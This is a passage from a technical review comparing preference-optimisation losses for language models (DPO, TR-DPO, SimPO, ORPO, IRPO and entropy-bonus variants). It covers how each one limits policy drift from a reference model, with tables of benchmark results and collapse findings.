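If preferences rank responses consistently and grow stronger with distance in the ranking, the policy may collapse onto a few responses, partly because of how responses are sampled. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, and both always beat a large set of poor responses. If A and B together make up 2 per cent of the samples, their average win rates differ by only 0.002, and IPO's target margin between them at β = 0.1 is 0.02 nats. Once the policy produces only A and B, the target margin is 1 nat.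 Improving the policy therefore strengthens the preferences used in the next round, even before the reference model is updated.

Sampling better responses more often also has benefits. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that a sampling distribution chosen to suit the preferences can guarantee that IPO gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other one, which no fixed distribution guarantees. The proof uses a distribution that favours preferred responses. The paper also identifies settings under which the repeated process converges, and extends its analysis of instability to DPO.

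### What limits the total drift

With a fixed reference model, DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy's total change on that pair grows. If the reference model is updated during training, the weight depends only on the change since recent updates, so the loss no longer limits the total change. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured this effect on dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, always computing the KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model. TR-DPO, which updates the reference model, moved about as far at β = 0.03 as ordinary DPO did at β = 0.01, so updating the reference model loosened the constraint about as much as dividing β by three.

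That ratio happens to match the idealised calculation for hard updates, since a pass through the dialogue data takes about 1,256 steps and an update every 512 steps divides it into three stretches. But soft updates at α = 0.6, which change the reference model after every step, moved the policy about as far at the same β. If the policy had reached its optimum before each update, soft updates would have moved it much further. The policies stopped where they did because the runs ended after one pass with a decaying learning rate. A longer run or a higher rate would probably have moved them further, because nothing in the loss prevents it.

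The models trained with a moving reference moved further without getting worse. At small divergences, their quality was similar to that of models trained with a fixed reference, as scored by GPT-4 on 150 provocative prompts. At larger divergences, the models with a fixed reference declined first, while those with a moving reference reached a higher peak. At matched divergence, TR-DPO also gave both the chosen and the rejected responses higher probabilities than DPO did, so less probability moved to responses outside the data. Lee and colleagues also found that TR-DPO moved further than DPO, but its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same divergence.

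The safe range is still limited. At β = 0.01, the model trained using TR-DPO with soft updates began to repeat words, which made its answers longer. This was not visible in the relative margins, because each update of the reference model had pulled them back towards zero. To detect such drift, a developer would have to keep a copy of the original model and measure the trained model's divergence from it on fresh samples.

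## Training without a reference model

Some losses leave out the reference model, which makes it possible to test how much the reference margin matters. The best known are SimPO (simple preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation).

### Two losses

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

L = −log σ(β · [log π(chosen) / length of chosen − log π(rejected) / length of rejected] − γ)

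Apart from its length normalisation, the SimPO loss is the DPO loss with every pair's reference margin replaced by the same constant, γ/β, where γ is called the target margin. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO uses β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, so the constant is 0.56 nats per token.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a problem with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data, the rejected responses became more probable too. ORPO therefore adds a mild penalty on the rejected response to the supervised loss. With p as the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, and odds as p/(1 − p), the loss is

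L = −log p(chosen) − λ · log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

When λ is 0.1 and p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the likelihood term supplies 93 per cent of the upward push on the chosen response. The downward push on the rejected response is a sixteenth as strong as the total upward push on the chosen one. ORPO is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning, and it can start from a model trained without it.

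Both losses need two forward passes per pair, where DPO needs four. Meng and colleagues measured about 20 per cent less running time and 10 per cent less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation. Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance also gives DPO most of this saving. ORPO also removes a training stage, although Hong and colleagues offset some of that saving by training several of their models for ten passes through the data.

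### The case for removal

DPO trains on the ratio of the model's probabilities to a reference model's, but the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO removes this mismatch by using average log-probability as the training score.

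The argument is weaker than it looks. Chat models usually sample one token at a time, so a response's chance of appearing depends on its total log-probability rather than its average. Average log-probability does guide beam search, which ranks several partial responses as it writes them. Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that ranking accuracy can rise while answers get worse also counts against treating the mismatch as a defect.

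The other argument is that staying close to a weak reference model does not help. Meng and colleagues suggest this after finding that, with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a smaller β could improve the win rate even though it increased divergence from the reference model.

### Results with recorded pairs

Meng and colleagues compared the losses from four starting points. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems, both as percentages.

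| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 / 28.1 | 15.1 / 21.8 | 14.7 / 42.2 | 21.5 / 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 / 40.5 | 26.8 / 40.3 | 24.5 / 36.9 | 32.1 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 / 46.3 | 18.2 / 38.7 | 12.2 / 50.0 | 22.0 / 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 / 68.7 | 40.3 / 49.8 | 28.5 / 64.6 | 44.7 / 50.7 |

SimPO has the highest win rate in every row, 4 to 6 points above DPO. Its search ranges allowed 48 combinations of hyperparameters, compared with 12 for DPO, which may explain a little of the gap. ORPO has lower win rates, but in three of the four settings it preserved or improved mathematics performance far better than SimPO and DPO did. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ORPO's likelihood term.

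Hong and colleagues had reported a large advantage for ORPO over DPO. On the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, ORPO had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 6.4 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for DPO. Their DPO runs used a learning rate of 0.000005, at least five times any rate Meng and colleagues tried, and Llama 2 7B trained with DPO produced text that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. With better-tuned baselines, ORPO trails DPO in all four rows above.

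SimPO both removes the reference model and normalises for length, so its lead does not show that removing the reference model helps. Without length normalisation, its win rate on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. With length normalisation but no target margin, the win rate was 16.8 per cent. Length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model, is the fairer comparison, and *Tulu 3* reports that it did better than SimPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* also describes a comparison in which DPO consistently beat two reference-free variants. Removing the reference model from KTO lowered its scores too, and Hybrid-DPO beat SimPO only when its reference model had been trained with SimPO.

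### What holds the policy back

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the target margin as SimPO's regularisation and an implicit KL penalty as DPO's. SimPO's loss keeps falling beyond the target, so despite the name, the target is not a stopping point like IPO's. The table compares the sigmoid weights of DPO at β = 0.1 and SimPO at β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, for two 200-token responses with a reference margin of zero.

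| Margin per token (nats) | Total margin (nats) | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.56 | 112 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 200 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 400 | about 0 | 0.03 |

SimPO's gradient is still large at margins where DPO's is almost zero, and raising γ increases it further. Meng and colleagues found that a larger γ lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses. The model ranked more held-out pairs correctly as γ increased, but its win rate first rose and then fell. Length normalisation keeps the policy from favouring long answers, but it does not limit the policy's distance from the reference model either.

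The learning rate and the number of updates do much more to limit how far the model moves. Meng and colleagues used learning rates between 0.0000003 and 0.000001 and made a single pass through the data, or about 480 updates at their batch size. They also credit the variety of the preference data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know with limiting this movement.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested how the learning rate affects SimPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At a rate of 0.000001, which suits DPO on this task, the model overoptimised at every target margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. At 0.0000002, SimPO worked well.

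ORPO anchors the policy to the dataset rather than to the starting model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* explains that the likelihood term keeps the policy near the data and stops probability from shifting to responses outside it. How well this works depends on λ. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with λ = 0.1, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones did not lose any. At λ = 0.5 their probabilities moved apart, and at λ = 1 both fell, so the likelihood term no longer prevented displacement. The λ = 1 model was also worse than the λ = 0.1 model at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, though better at open-ended writing.

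### How far the policy moves

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model is "reasonably small" and falls as β rises, though less sharply than DPO's. But they measured it on held-out chosen responses, which the policy did not generate, so they could have missed probability that moved to other kinds of text. No study appears to have measured the divergence on a policy's own samples after offline training without a reference model.

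The nearest substitute comes from *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), which applied the official SimPO recipe to the SimPO paper's own fine-tuned checkpoint. During training, the average negative log-probability of the model's samples under that checkpoint rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. The KL divergence is this figure minus the policy's entropy. If the entropy stayed at 1.35, the divergence would be about 2.5 nats per token, roughly three times what Song and colleagues found for DPO on summaries. If the entropy rose, the divergence would be smaller. The models and tasks also differ, so this is only a hint that SimPO moves further than the SimPO paper's measurement suggests.

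Changes in behaviour are another indirect measure of how far a model has moved. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models contentious questions before and after preference training on UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The table shows how many percentage points the average probability of a neutral stance fell.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
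|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Immigration | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Climate change | 18 | 10 | 24 |

SimPO shifted the answers most on two of the three topics. On climate change, PPO, which had an explicit KL penalty, shifted them more than DPO did, so a small divergence does not necessarily mean a small change in stance. Bhatia and colleagues consider all these shifts minor compared with those from supervised fine-tuning.

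### Entropy as a substitute for the reference model

Çağatan and Akgün gave SimPO a derivation like DPO's. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, H:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π)

The best policy is then exp(r/α)/Z. The remaining steps of DPO's derivation give SimPO without length normalisation or a target margin. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives all N possible responses the same probability. For that reference model, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log N − H(π), so maximising the policy's entropy H(π) means staying close to random strings of tokens. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on a single answer, but it does nothing to preserve fluent language.

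The difference between a KL penalty and a length-normalised entropy bonus matters most when the policy generates its own training responses. Suppose it produces a 50-token string of nonsense with a log-probability of −50, and the string's log-probability under the reference model is −300. At a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 250 = 12.5 from the reward, while the entropy bonus adds 0.05. If the reward model scores the string highly, the objective with the entropy bonus has no term that discourages it.

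Çağatan and Akgün tested this online with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using an algorithm similar to PPO and six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. Learning rates in the table are in millionths.

| Model size | KL penalty, rate 1 | Entropy bonus, rate 1 | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | stable | overoptimised | stable at 0.1 |
| 2.8B | stable | overoptimised | overoptimised at 0.1 and 0.05 |
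| 6.9B | stable | overoptimised | stable at 0.1 |

Even in the stable runs, the entropy bonus contributed little, since the 1-billion-parameter model improved about as much at the lower rate with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The bonus rose during training in runs that overoptimised and fell in stable runs. Divergence alone did not separate good runs from bad ones, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at divergences where the other two did not. With the entropy bonus, divergence between successive policies also kept growing, even with much tighter limits on each update.

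Reversing the sign, so that the objective penalised entropy, rescued the smallest model at the higher rate. No coefficient worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration once, and the entropy and KL terms were not equally strong. They divided only the entropy term by response length. For a 53-token summary, their largest entropy coefficient amounts to 0.009 per response, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a weak entropy bonus fails to restrain the policy. A stronger bonus would hardly be safer, because it would reward improbable text more.

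### Learning the margin from the data

Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization (IRPO) does without a given reference model but keeps a KL penalty in its derivation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, treat the chosen responses as samples from an unknown "winning policy" π_w and the rejected ones as samples from a "losing policy" π_l. Their objective is

maximise E[r − β log π_l] − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

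The same steps as in DPO lead to a loss in which log(π_w/π_l) replaces the reference model's log-probability. Both π_w and π_l are unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish chosen from rejected responses estimates their ratio. If the classifier gives the chosen response an 80 per cent chance of being a winner and the rejected one 30 per cent, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, so the pair's baseline margin is 2.2 nats. SimPO would instead use the same constant for every pair.

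The KL penalty in this objective restrains less than its form suggests. Expanding it gives

E[r] + β · H(π) + β · E[log π_w − log π_l]

which is an entropy bonus plus a bonus for resembling the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. Nonsense that is equally improbable under both policies incurs no penalty, because the two logarithms cancel.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama rows use the same model with different reward models labelling the data.

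| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.0% | 43.5% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer labels | 46.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4% | 32.8% | 28.1% | 28.0% |

With length normalisation, IRPO beats DPO in every row and SimPO in one. Jang and colleagues emphasise that IRPO has no γ to tune, so a full search takes 11 hours in total, compared with 27 for SimPO. However, DPO's search took only 6 hours. A single IRPO run also took longer, at 3.7 hours compared with 2.0 for DPO and 1.5 for SimPO, because its classifier is a language model that needs training. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 78.1 per cent to between 51 and 57 with all four losses, so the learned margin did not preserve mathematical performance any better.

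### Putting the reference model back

Li and colleagues ran the reverse test, adding a reference model to a loss that lacked one. Their main loss ranks responses by average log-probability per token, like SimPO without the target margin. Trained with this loss on lists of driving decisions, Llama 2 7B picked the best response in 99.5 per cent of unseen lists, but 96 per cent of its samples degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

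They trace the collapse to a shift in the model's internal states that is almost the same for chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on the loss.

Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse. This fits the mathematics of DPO, where the reference model changes the size of an update but not its direction. Ordinary DPO avoided collapse even with three times the usual training, which Li and colleagues attribute to its updates stopping at a small margin per token. SimPO collapsed on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 when they trained all the parameters of the base models for about two passes through its official data, but not when they followed the official recipe, starting from a fine-tuned model. Adding a likelihood term to the main loss did not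 prevent collapse. The sum of the learning rates over a run did predict it. Li and colleagues used that sum to forecast a collapse between steps 200 and 300, and the model collapsed by step 250.

In offline training, a constant or learned margin can replace the reference model as the baseline for each pair, provided the loss also normalises for length. Çağatan and Akgün support this by observing that reference margins stay in a narrow range during DPO training, but they plotted batch averages, which hide large differences between pairs. A low learning rate and few updates can replace whatever restraint the reference model provides, but developers must find the right setting again for each model. In online training, the reference model also scores the policy's new responses, and neither entropy nor a low learning rate has reliably replaced this scoring.
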